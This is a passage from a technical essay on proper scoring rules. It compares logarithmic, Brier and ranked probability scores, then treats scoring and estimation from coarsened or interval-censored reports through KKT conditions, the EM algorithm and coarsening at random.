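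The extra expected loss from a wrong report is the gap between G and the tangent plane. For the logarithm this gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for the Brier score it is Σ (p_k − q_k)². The Brier score therefore penalises an error of a given size equally, whichever outcomes it affects. Suppose the true distribution is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), and a forecaster moves 0.009 of probability to outcome 1. The extra Brier loss is 0.00016 whether the probability comes from outcome 2 or outcome 3. The extra log loss is 0.0005 if it comes from outcome 2 and 0.014 if it comes from outcome 3, nearly 27 times as much.

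### Local scores

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so that S(q, k) = s(q_k) for some function s. The Brier score is not local, because it includes the term Σ q_j², which depends on the whole report. If outcome 1 occurs, the report (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a Brier loss of 0.5, while (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a loss of 0.454. The second report scores better even though it gives outcome 1 less probability.

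To find all the local proper scores, suppose that s has a derivative and that there are at least three outcomes. The forecaster maximises Σ p_k s(q_k) subject to Σ q_k = 1. Lagrange's method gives p_k s'(q_k) = λ for every k. If the score is proper, the honest report must satisfy this condition whenever every p_k is positive:

p_k s'(p_k) = λ for every k

The multiplier λ might depend on p, so this does not yet show that x s'(x) is the same for every x. But take any two positive numbers x and z with x + z < 1. Some distribution over three outcomes has both of them as entries, so x s'(x) = z s'(z). To compare x with another number y, choose z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below 1. Then

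x s'(x) = z s'(z) = y s'(y)

Therefore x s'(x) is a constant c, and integrating s'(x) = c/x gives

s(x) = c ln x + d

Strict propriety requires c > 0, because c = 0 makes the score constant and a negative c makes the honest report the worst one. If s can differ between outcomes, the same argument shows that d can differ too, but c must be the same for every outcome.

More proper scores count as local if we weaken the definition of locality. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) lets the score depend on the probabilities of the outcome and its specified neighbours. We can compute some of these scores from probabilities known only up to a common factor, but we need that factor to compute the logarithmic score.

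### Why two outcomes are not enough

With two outcomes, the entries of p are always x and 1 − x, so the Lagrange condition compares only these two values:

x s'(x) = (1 − x) s'(1 − x)

This says only that the function h(x) = x s'(x) is symmetric about ½. Any positive symmetric h gives a strictly proper score. If the forecaster believes p and reports x, the slope of the expected score is

h(x) (p − x) / (x(1 − x))

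which is positive when x is below p and negative when it is above. Setting h(x) = 1 gives the logarithm. Setting h(x) = 2x(1 − x) gives s(x) = 2x − x², which is the Brier score up to scale and a constant. The Brier score is local here because the report's other entry is always 1 − x.

The same function fails with three outcomes. If the score is 2q_k − q_k², a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets the highest expected score by reporting about (0.613, 0.355, 0.032).

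Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, overlook this exception. They set out to show that the logarithm is the only score that is local, strictly proper and additive when a forecaster predicts in stages. The first step of their proof takes two outcomes, derives the symmetry condition above, and concludes that s'(x) = c/x. This does not follow, since s'(x) = 2(1 − x) satisfies the condition as well. Their second step moves to three outcomes, but only checks that the logarithm satisfies the additivity equation

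s(rt) = s(r) + s(t) + C

The theorem is correct, and there are two easy ways to repair its proof. One is to run the first step with three outcomes, which gives the logarithm without the additivity assumption. The other is to solve the second step's equation, whose only continuous solutions are c ln t − C.

### Scores without derivatives

*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) proves the uniqueness theorem as part of a study of how to grade students who give probabilities as answers. The proof assumes that s is differentiable. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) removes this assumption but still requires that a higher probability on the correct outcome always gives a better score.

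Aczel and Ostrowski had already proved a stronger result, which assumes neither property, in their 1973 paper *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*. They credited Fischer with the first such proof, a year earlier. They consider two distributions that differ only in two entries. Each must be the best report for a forecaster who believes it, which gives two inequalities, and combining these shows that s never decreases as its argument rises. A function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point. They take one such point, r, and use the same inequalities to show that s has a derivative at every other point x, with x s'(x) = r s'(r).

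They also note that McCarthy announced the theorem in 1956, crediting Gleason, without excluding the case of two outcomes. McCarthy later recalled an error about two possible weathers, which was probably this one. With two outcomes, a local proper score need not even be continuous. McCutcheon constructs a strictly proper one that jumps at probabilities of one third and two thirds.

### Forecasts in stages

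The logarithm turns products into sums, so a forecaster who predicts in stages receives the same total score as one who forecasts all the outcomes at once. Polson and Zantedeschi use the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to show that the Brier score lacks this property. Suppose the forecaster first predicts whether outcome 1 will occur, then chooses between outcomes 2 and 3 if it does not. The forecasts are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). If outcome 2 occurs, the log losses are 0.693 and 0.511, which add up to 1.204, the same as the loss for a single forecast over all three outcomes. The Brier losses are 0.50 and 0.32, which add up to 0.82, while the single forecast has a Brier loss of 0.78.

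This can change who wins. In an example from McCutcheon, two people forecast rain in New York and Tokyo, treating the events as independent. It then rains in both cities.

| Probability of rain in New York and Tokyo | Squared errors, cities scored separately | Brier loss over the four combinations | Log loss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.386 |
| 1/3 and 4/5 | 0.484 | 0.844 | 1.322 |

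The second forecaster wins if we add up the squared errors for the cities, but loses if we treat the weather in both cities as a single outcome. Each forecaster's log loss is the same by either method.

Additivity also makes the log loss easier to compute when there are many possible outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and 2^63 possible sets of results. To compute the log loss, the scorer needs only the forecaster's probability for each match as it comes up. The Brier loss over complete sets of results requires a probability for every set.

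McCutcheon's most direct argument for locality uses a coin and a die, both possibly biased. If the coin lands tails, someone rolls the die. The outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice reports (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier loss is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Both gave heads the same probability, so Amy's loss is higher only because of her forecast for the die, which isn't rolled in this case.

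### Optimal predictions over long sequences

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, gives a different reason to prefer log loss that applies even with two outcomes. Vovk considers algorithms that predict an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. An algorithm is optimal for a sequence if its total loss is never more than some fixed amount above that of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time.

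Vovk proves that any algorithm optimal under log loss is also optimal under every computable proper loss that satisfies a curvature condition called mixability. The Brier loss satisfies it, and so does the spherical loss, which is based on q_k divided by the length of the vector q. An algorithm that is optimal under either of these two losses is not always optimal under log loss.

For example, suppose an event never happens, and an algorithm gives it probability 1/t in round t, starting from round 2. The squared errors add up to less than 0.65 however long the sequence runs, so the algorithm is optimal under the Brier loss. Its total log loss after T rounds is ln T, which grows without limit and reaches 13.8 after a million rounds. The totals differ because giving an impossible event a small probability m adds about m to the log loss but only m² to the squared error. Vovk shows that, on some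 sequences, an algorithm that is optimal under the Brier loss can have excess log loss that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

Log loss is therefore the more selective test in the long run. But the fixed amount can be arbitrarily large, so we can't conclude from the theorem which score will better separate two forecasters after 50 questions.

### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

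The most common objection to the logarithmic score is that it has no lower limit. Shuford and colleagues raised it themselves, asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" McCutcheon replies that the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 27.6 nats, even when an outcome given a probability of one in a trillion occurs. Like MacKay, McCutcheon compares the infinite penalty for a zero to a gambler's losses, and considers it fair. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of belief, but it doesn't help a teacher whose student has made a typing error. A floor under the reported probabilities does help, but the score is then no longer strictly proper for beliefs below the floor.

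Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, finds that risk-averse forecasters hedge less under the logarithmic score than under the other two in most of the cases he examines, even though its penalty is unlimited. He scales the three scores so that they give the same mark to a forecast that is certain and correct, and the same lower mark to a uniform forecast. He measures each forecaster's risk tolerance as a sum of money that reflects how large a gamble they will accept. When there are two outcomes and the difference between the two marks is a tenth of this sum, the reported probability differs from the forecaster's belief by at most about 0.03 under the logarithmic score. The largest difference is somewhat greater under the other two.

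The reason is that, for reports up to about 0.88, the payment varies less between outcomes under the logarithmic score. This result depends on how Bickel rescales the scores. The distortion is small for ordinary payments. With four outcomes and a risk tolerance of $10,000, a payment below $750 per nat keeps every reported probability within 0.03 of the forecaster's belief.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, such as 10^−5 and 10^−10, when forecasters seldom have a good reason to choose one over the other. McCutcheon replies that the choice usually has little effect on the expected loss. Even reporting 10^−50 for an outcome with a true probability of 10^−5 adds only about 0.001 nats. Where tiny probabilities are unavoidable, as with complete tournament results, they are products of ordinary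 probabilities that the forecaster can judge.

This reply concerns averages, but Selten also worried about comparing two theories on actual data. If the rare outcome occurs, the theory that gave it probability 10^−10 loses 11.5 nats to the one that gave it 10^−5, enough to cancel an average lead of 0.01 nats over a thousand questions. Under the likelihood principle this result is correct, because the data favour the other theory by that much. But the result is only as reliable as the tiny probabilities, which may be little more than guesses.

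Selten also wanted the extra expected loss from believing q when p is true to equal that from believing p when q is true. The Brier score, unlike log loss, has this symmetry. McCutcheon answers with an example. One forecaster reports ½ for an event with probability ¼, and another reports ¼ for an event with probability ½. Their extra Brier losses are equal. But if each also reports the true probability of the other's event, and we score the four combinations of the two independent events, the extra losses become 0.063 and 0.078, although neither forecaster has made a new mistake. Under log loss, adding a correct forecast of an independent event never changes the extra loss.

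### Near misses

When outcomes have a natural order, a local score does not reward probability placed near the outcome that occurs. Suppose the outcomes are low, medium and high rainfall, and rainfall is high. The reports (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same log loss, although the first assigns 0.6 to medium, the category next to high, and the second assigns it to low. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have long favoured scores sensitive to distance.

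One such score, the ranked probability score, adds the squared errors for the questions "is it low?" and "is it low or medium?" This gives a loss of 0.68 for the first report and 1.00 for the second. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to quantities such as temperature by using every possible threshold. It is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, replies that the CRPS can give the better score to a forecast that assigned no probability to what happened. The CRPS gives a forecast its best score when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave values near the median no probability. The same thing can happen with three categories. If rainfall is medium, the report (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gave medium rainfall no probability, has a ranked probability loss of 0.50, lower than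 the 0.64 for (0.8, 0.2, 0).

Du also points out that changing the scale of measurement, for example from rainfall to its logarithm, can change which forecast scores better under the CRPS. The difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of their densities at the observed value. These are good reasons to use log loss when the question is how well a forecast predicted the data. They are weaker when an error does more harm the further the forecast is from the outcome, as it does for an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall.

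### Choosing between scores

Strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as the earlier example of two partly informed forecasters showed. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these differences can remain even with unlimited data. In an example from Du, the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right mean, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other ½. The extra log loss is 0.318 for the wide forecast and 0.807 for the narrow one, so the wide forecast does better. Under the CRPS, the extra losses are 0.092 and 0.046, respectively, so the narrow forecast does better.

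Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that the CRPS always has this preference when two forecasts misjudge the spread by the same factor in opposite directions. Log loss usually has the opposite preference. They also used both scores to rank leading entrants in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths. One entrant rose from sixth under log loss to second under the CRPS, while another fell from fourth to eighth.

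The choice of score can matter less when the scorer averages over many questions. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The rank correlation between total marks under the logarithmic and quadratic (Brier) scores was 0.991. But on one question, a tenth of the students would have fallen in rank by at least 21% of the class under the quadratic score instead of the logarithmic one. Bickel recommends the logarithmic score for exams partly because a student who gave the correct answer a higher probability than a classmate did can never receive a lower mark than that classmate for the question.

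For yes-or-no forecasts, a theorem of Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, shows that under mild conditions every proper score is a weighted total of the losses from decisions about whether to take a precaution. Each decision has a threshold, the probability of loss above which the precaution is worth taking. If a precaution costs £1 and prevents a loss of £100, the threshold is 0.01. Proper scores differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a threshold of 0.5. The logarithmic score therefore suits a client deciding whether to evacuate a town at a 1% risk of flooding better than one deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

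## What if only a set containing the outcome is reported?

To compute the log loss −ln q_k, we need to know which outcome occurred, but the observer often learns less than that. A doctor who examines a patient every six months knows only that a disease returned between two visits. A survey may ask for people's decade of birth but not the year.

A coarse report gives only a set A that contains the outcome. An exact report is the special case in which A has one member. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) introduced a general model of coarse reports, which covers rounded, grouped, censored and missing data. In this section, "report" means the message about the outcome, "reporter" means the person who sends it, and q is the forecast.

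### Scoring a set

Let Q(A) be the total probability the forecast gives to the members of A. The natural loss after the report A is −ln Q(A), which is the ordinary log loss when A has one member. If the forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the report is {2, 3}, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693.

Let P(A) be the probability that the scorer receives the report A. It may be smaller than the probability that the outcome lies in A, because the reporter may send a different set that also contains the outcome. The expected loss is

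−Σ P(A) ln Q(A)

where the sum runs over all the sets that the reporter might send. Extra probability on outcome k raises Q(A) for every A that contains k, so it lowers the expected loss at the rate

R_k = the sum of P(A)/Q(A) over the sets A that contain k

When all reports are exact, R_k is the ratio p_k/q_k from the earlier KKT proof. The stationarity condition is now R_k = λ − μ_k, where μ_k ≥ 0 and μ_k q_k = 0 as before. To find λ, multiply both sides by q_k and add up over the outcomes. The right-hand side becomes λ. On the left, each P(A)/Q(A) is multiplied by the q_k of every member of A, and these sum to Q(A), so the total is Σ P(A) = 1. Therefore λ = 1, and the KKT conditions are

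R_k ≤ 1 for every k, with R_k = 1 wherever q_k > 0

The tangent-line inequality ln t ≤ t − 1 shows that these conditions are sufficient. Suppose q satisfies them, and let q′ be any other forecast, with totals Q′(A). The expected loss of q minus that of q′ is

Σ P(A) ln(Q′(A)/Q(A)) ≤ Σ P(A) Q′(A)/Q(A) − 1 = Σ q′_k R_k − 1 ≤ 0

so q′ cannot have a lower expected loss. The two can tie only if Q′(A) = Q(A) for every set that the reporter might send, because ln t = t − 1 only at t = 1. All the best forecasts therefore agree on every Q(A), even if they disagree on individual outcomes.

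### Three reporters

Suppose the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and consider three reporters. A coin-tossing reporter names the outcome on heads and says only "1" or "not 1" on tails. A yes-or-no reporter always says "1" or "not 1". A selective reporter names outcomes 1 and 2 but reports {2, 3} when outcome 3 occurs.

| Reporter | P({1}) | P({2}) | P({3}) | P({2, 3}) | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
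| Coin-tossing | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Yes-or-no | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q_1 = 0.5 and q_2 + q_3 = 0.5 |
| Selective | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

With the coin-tossing reporter, the honest forecast gives R_2 = 0.15/0.3 + 0.25/0.5 = 1, and R_1 and R_3 are also 1, so the honest forecast is optimal.

With the yes-or-no reporter, the conditions require only that outcomes 2 and 3 have a total probability of 0.5, so the honest forecast ties with many others.

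With the selective reporter, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which differs from the true distribution. At this forecast, R_1 and R_2 are both 1 and R_3 is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so all the conditions hold. Its expected loss is 0.693, compared with 0.846 for the honest forecast. The forecaster gains by moving probability from outcome 3 to outcome 2, because outcome 2 belongs to every reported set that contains outcome 3 and also to {2}.

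### Self-consistency and the EM algorithm

Multiplying the KKT conditions by q_k gives an equation that holds for every outcome, including those with q_k = 0:

q_k = the sum of P(A) × q_k/Q(A) over the sets A that contain k

The factor q_k/Q(A) is the forecast's probability for outcome k, given that the outcome lies in A. The right-hand side therefore divides each report among the outcomes in its set, in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and adds up each outcome's shares. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, calls a forecast self-consistent if this procedure returns the same forecast.

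The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a forecast with no zeros, computes the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the new forecast and repeats. Dividing the reports is the expectation step. Taking the totals as the new forecast is the maximisation step, because observed frequencies are the best fit to exact data. The following table shows the algorithm with the coin-tossing reporter.

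| Step | Forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.9253 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.275, 0.225) | 0.8627 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2875, 0.2125) | 0.8617 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.29375, 0.20625) | 0.8615 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.8614 |

The error halves at each step after the first because half of the reports of outcomes 2 and 3 are coarse. If 99% were coarse, halving the error would take about 69 steps.

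A step never raises the expected loss. If it changes q to q′, then Q′(A)/Q(A) is the average of q′_k/q_k over the members of A, with weights q_k/Q(A). By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms. Multiplying by P(A) and summing over the sets A shows that the expected loss falls by at least Σ q′_k ln(q′_k/q_k). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old, so it is positive unless q′ = q. Turnbull's proof instead uses an approximation that holds near the solution.

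A self-consistent forecast need not be the best one. If q_k is zero, the equation for outcome k becomes 0 = 0, and the algorithm can never raise q_k. *Maximum Likelihood for Interval Censored Data* (Gentleman and Geyer, 1993) gives an example equivalent to six reports on three outcomes: {1} once, {3} once, {1, 2} twice and {2, 3} twice. The forecast (1/2, 0, 1/2) is self-consistent, with an average loss of 0.693. But R_2 = (1/3)/(1/2) + (1/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, which exceeds 1, so the forecast isn't optimal. The best forecast is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with an average loss of 0.637.

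Gentleman and Geyer therefore recommend the KKT conditions as the test for when to stop the algorithm. The test needs almost no extra computation, because each step already computes the R_k. If a forecast fails the test, the tangent-line argument shows that its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most the largest R_k minus 1.

### What the reports identify

The forecast q is unique if the values Q(A) determine it. These values are the product of a matrix and q. The matrix has one row for each set that the reporter might send and one column for each outcome, and each entry is 1 if the outcome belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. If the matrix has rank K, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others, only one q gives these values.

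The coin-tossing reporter's sets have rank 3, so p is identified. The yes-or-no reporter's sets, {1} and {2, 3}, have rank 2, because the columns for outcomes 2 and 3 are the same. The selective reporter's sets also have rank 3, so the best forecast is unique even though it is wrong.

Gentleman and Geyer prove a sharper version of the rank condition. Any outcome with R_k below 1 has probability zero in every best forecast, so we can leave out its column and check only that the remaining columns are linearly independent.

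The true distribution can be identified without exact reports. Suppose the reporter always sends a pair containing the outcome that occurred and one of the other two, chosen by a fair coin toss. The scorer receives {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. These three sets have rank 3, and the best forecast is the true distribution, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), although the scorer never learns exactly which outcome occurred.

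Identification can also fail when, for every pair of outcomes, some reports include one and exclude the other. Suppose there are four outcomes, depending on whether it rains in the morning and whether it rains in the afternoon, and each report covers only one half of the day. The reports identify the probability of rain in each half, but not the probability of rain in both halves. If each half has a 0.5 probability of rain, the reports are equally consistent with the two halves being independent and with rain either all day or not at all. The matrix has four rows but only rank 3. Turnbull's conditions for uniqueness with a finite outcome set rule out outcomes that always appear together, but not this example.

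Even when p is identified, coarse reports weaken the incentive to forecast accurately. With the coin-tossing reporter, a forecast of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an expected loss 0.026 nats above the minimum, half the 0.052 under exact reports. If only 1% of reports on outcomes 2 and 3 were exact, the extra loss would be 0.0005 nats, or 5 pence at £100 per nat.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou (2025), in *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?*, use a quantitative version of identification for continuous data, called information preservation. Any change in the parameters must change the distribution of coarse reports by at least a fixed multiple α of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, the extra expected loss is then at least 2α² times the squared error in the parameters, as long as the error is not too large. They apply this to workers who choose the best-paid of several occupations, when the analyst sees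 each worker's income but not the occupation. Their loss is generally not convex in the parameters, whereas −Σ P(A) ln Q(A) is always convex for an unrestricted forecast over finitely many outcomes.

### Why not average the log loss over the set?

Averaging −ln q_k over the members of A instead, because any of them could have occurred, does not give a proper score. The average gives each member of A a weight of P(A)/|A|, whatever the forecast. Let w_k be the total weight on outcome k across all possible reports. The expected loss is then −Σ w_k ln q_k, so by Gibbs' inequality the best forecast is w, which need not be the true distribution.

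With the coin-tossing reporter, outcomes 2 and 3 each receive half of the 0.25 for {2, 3}, which gives w = (0.5, 0.275, 0.225). A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) should therefore report w instead. The EM algorithm also produces w after one step from equal probabilities. Maximizing the averaged score gives only the result of that first step, whereas later steps of the algorithm divide the reports again in the new proportions.

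With the yes-or-no reporter, the unique best forecast under the averaged score always gives outcomes 2 and 3 equal probabilities, but the reports contain no evidence for an equal split.

### Coarsening at random

The selective reporter misleads the scorer because the choice of report depends on the outcome in a way that −ln Q(A) does not account for. The reporter sends {2, 3} only when outcome 3 occurs, but the scorer takes it to mean only that outcome 1 did not occur.

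Heitjan and Rubin's condition, coarsening at random (CAR), rules this out by requiring that the chance of reporting A be the same for every outcome in A. The coin-tossing reporter satisfies CAR because the chance of reporting {2, 3} is one half whether the outcome is 2 or 3. The selective reporter violates it because these chances are 0 and 1.

Under CAR, the honest forecast q = p is optimal for every p. Let c(A) be the probability that the reporter sends A when the outcome lies in A. Then P(A) is c(A) times the true probability that the outcome lies in A. If q = p, each P(A)/Q(A) equals c(A), so R_k is the sum of c(A) over the sets that contain k. This sum is 1 because the reporter must send some set containing k when outcome k occurs. Therefore all the KKT conditions hold.

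*Ignorability for Categorical Data* (Jaeger, 2005) proves that, when every outcome has a positive probability, CAR holds exactly when a listener who hears A gets the right probabilities by conditioning p on A. When the selective reporter reports {2, 3}, outcome 3 has certainly occurred, but conditioning on {2, 3} gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.6.

The fair-die example in *Robust probability updating*, by van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), shows how badly the score can fail. The reporter sends either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}, and tosses a coin to choose between them when the result is 3 or 4. A listener who hears {1, 2, 3, 4} might give the result 3 a probability of 1/4, but it occurs in only 1/6 of such cases. A forecaster whose loss is −ln Q(A), where A is the reported set, can reduce that loss to zero by putting all the probability on 3 and 4, because both sets then have a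 forecast probability of 1. The honest forecast has a loss of 0.405.

No reporter who uses only these two sets can satisfy CAR. A result of 1 or 2 always leads to {1, 2, 3, 4}, and a result of 5 or 6 always leads to {3, 4, 5, 6}, so CAR would require a result of 3 to lead to both sets with certainty.

If the scorer knows how the reporter chooses which set to report, the scorer can solve the problem by multiplying each q_k by the probability of the report A when outcome k occurs, summing over the members of A, and taking minus the logarithm of the sum. With the selective reporter, {2, 3} is then scored as an exact report of outcome 3.

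If nobody knows how the reporter chooses which set to report, but someone will later reveal the exact outcome, van Ommen and colleagues recommend the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss. After {1, 2, 3, 4}, this forecast assigns probability 1/3 to each of 1 and 2 and 1/6 to each of 3 and 4. After {3, 4, 5, 6}, it assigns 1/6 to each of 3 and 4 and 1/3 to each of 5 and 6. Its expected log loss is 1.330 however the reporter chooses, compared with 1.386 for assigning 1/4 to each of the four results in the reported set.

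### Where the condition is plausible

Van Ommen and colleagues note that CAR holds automatically if the possible reports do not overlap. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who orders a second test only if the first is positive. Every patient with a negative first test produces the same report, whatever the second test would have shown. The scorer can therefore use −ln Q(A) safely, but cannot learn from the reports how often the second test would have been positive after a negative first test.

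CAR also holds if the reporter picks one of several ways of dividing up the outcomes, without looking at the actual outcome, and then reports which part contains it, as the coin-tossing reporter does. Statisticians call this coarsening completely at random, and Jaeger argues that it is usually the most reasonable version of CAR to assume.

Other kinds of CAR are possible but fragile. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, discuss a reporter who always sends a pair, and note that a biased coin can violate CAR. If the coin pairs outcome 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, each with probability 0.6, the best forecast is (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Gill and Grünwald expect CAR to hold only rarely in practice unless the coarsening is completely at random.

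The condition may also hold only within groups. van der Burg (2025), in *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods*, states it conditional on the other variables the analyst observes. In the earlier example with two equally likely contexts, the true distributions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in context A and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) in context B. Suppose all reports in A are exact, while 90% of those in B give only "1" or "not 1". CAR holds in each context, and separate forecasts recover both distributions. If the scorer ignores the context, the best single forecast is (0.5, 0.324, 0.176), because the exact reports of outcomes 2 and 3 come mostly from A, where outcome 2 is twice as likely as outcome 3.

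### Can data test the condition?

With a finite outcome set and no other assumptions, the reports alone can never refute coarsening at random (CAR). Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) summarized this result as "CAR is everything" and proved it in *Coarsening at random*.

The KKT conditions give a short proof. Take any distribution of reports and a best forecast q. Suppose that q is the true distribution and that each outcome in A leads to the report A with chance P(A)/Q(A). For an outcome with q_k > 0, these chances sum to R_k = 1. For an outcome with q_k = 0, they may sum to less than 1, and we can let the reporter name the outcome exactly the rest of the time. This doesn't change the distribution of reports, because the outcome never occurs. The resulting model satisfies CAR and produces the original distribution of reports.

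For the selective reporter, the imagined world has the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0). When outcome 2 occurs in that world, the reporter sends {2} 60% of the time and {2, 3} the other 40%. Even an unlimited number of reports could not distinguish this world from the real one, in which every report of {2, 3} comes from outcome 3.

*Updating Probabilities* replies that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because we may already know that the imagined world is false. If we know that outcome 3 sometimes occurs, the selective reporter's data refute CAR, since the only world that fits them under CAR has q_3 = 0. Looking up the exact outcome behind a few reports of {2, 3} would also refute CAR, because every one would be outcome 3 rather than outcome 2, as the fitted world implies.

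Jaeger's *Ignorability for Categorical Data* distinguishes two versions of CAR. The strong version, used so far, applies to every outcome in A, and the weak version only to those that can occur. Under the weak version, even the false stopping point (1/2, 0, 1/2) in Gentleman and Geyer's example fits the reports if outcome 1 is reported as {1} a third of the time and as {1, 2} otherwise, and outcome 3 as {3} a third of the time and as {2, 3} otherwise. The strong version rules this out, because outcome 2 would have to be reported as {1, 2} and as {2, 3} with probability two thirds each, which add up to more than one.

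Jaeger also shows that strong CAR becomes testable if the statistician restricts the possible distributions. In an example with two yes-or-no variables, the model requires the second variable to match the first with the same probability whether the first is yes or no. The best fit under strong CAR fails to reproduce the observed frequencies of the reports. A large enough sample would therefore reject the combination of strong CAR and the model, but would not show which of the two was wrong.

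Without an assumption about the reporter, the data give only a range of possible distributions. The statistician can divide each coarse report among its members in any way, and every division gives a distribution that fits the data. For the selective reporter, q_1 is 0.5 and q_3 can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The CAR answer is at one end of this range and the truth is at the other. For the coin-tossing reporter, q_3 can be anything from 0.10 to 0.35. Jaeger considers such ranges usually too wide to be useful, which is a practical reason for assuming CAR even when nobody can test it.

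### Interval-censored data

Statisticians developed much of this theory for interval-censored data, which arise when a study checks on people or machines only from time to time. If a patient is well at one visit and ill at the next, the illness began between the two visits. The outcomes are short periods of time, and the reported set for each patient contains the periods between those visits.

In 1973 Peto fitted distributions to such data with Newton's method, which requires a large matrix of second derivatives at each step. Turnbull replaced Newton's method with the self-consistency equation, an idea that Efron had used in 1967 for studies that end before every event has happened. Turnbull's method also allows reports of arbitrary sets, such as one that an instrument's reading was either too high or too low.

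Turnbull acknowledged that the algorithm is occasionally slow. In an example with three periods and one report each of {1}, {3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the best forecast is (1/2, 0, 1/2). Starting from equal probabilities, the algorithm gives the middle period a probability of 1/(3 + n) after n steps. If we stop when no probability changes by more than 0.0001 in a step, as Turnbull suggests, the middle period still has a probability of about 0.01. The algorithm is slow here because R_2 is exactly 1 at the optimum, so the expected loss is almost flat there. The loss at the stopping point is within about 0.0001 of the minimum, by the bound from the KKT conditions.

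Gentleman and Geyer applied the KKT conditions to data on 46 breast cancer patients who had received radiotherapy, using the intervals in which the cosmetic results of treatment deteriorated. Only 14 periods could have positive probability, and six of those had probability zero in the best fit. They then set the probability of one more period, from 6 to 7 months, to zero and ran the algorithm again. It converged to a self-consistent answer, but R_k for that period was about 1.13, which violates the KKT conditions. The algorithm could not correct this error because it cannot change a probability of zero. In the best fit, the period has a probability of 0.033.

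They also proved that, as the number of patients grows, the estimate approaches the set of distributions that agree with the truth at the times when visits can occur. If every patient came only at 6 and 12 months, the data would never show how the onsets were spread within the first six months. The theorem assumes that visit times are independent of the time of onset. Patients who make an appointment because they feel ill violate this assumption, much as the selective reporter violates CAR.

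Researchers are still working on both the condition and the estimator. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) finds several inconsistencies in how earlier work on survival times characterised CAR. Cui (2022), in *From Risk Sets to Martingales*, extends the self-consistency equation to pairs of event times, such as the onset of disease in each of two eyes. The reports are rectangles, and the algorithm divides each one among the smaller cells inside it.

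*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) bounds the probability that the next patient's event will come after a given time. One pair of bounds gives Turnbull's estimate a weight of n/(n + 1), where n is the number of patients, and lets the remaining 1/(n + 1), about 2% for 46 patients, fall anywhere. A second pair divides each patient's weight equally among the patients whose intervals lie inside that patient's own. The paper combines the two pairs by taking the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds. In simulations, the combined bounds were calibrated, while those based on Turnbull's estimate alone were not.

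The combined bounds always lie inside the range obtained by filling in the unknown event times in every possible way. Loots and Coolen, like Gentleman and Geyer, assume that visits are independent of event times, but they prove that the wider range is calibrated even without it.

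## What if some outcomes are missing, late or never observed?

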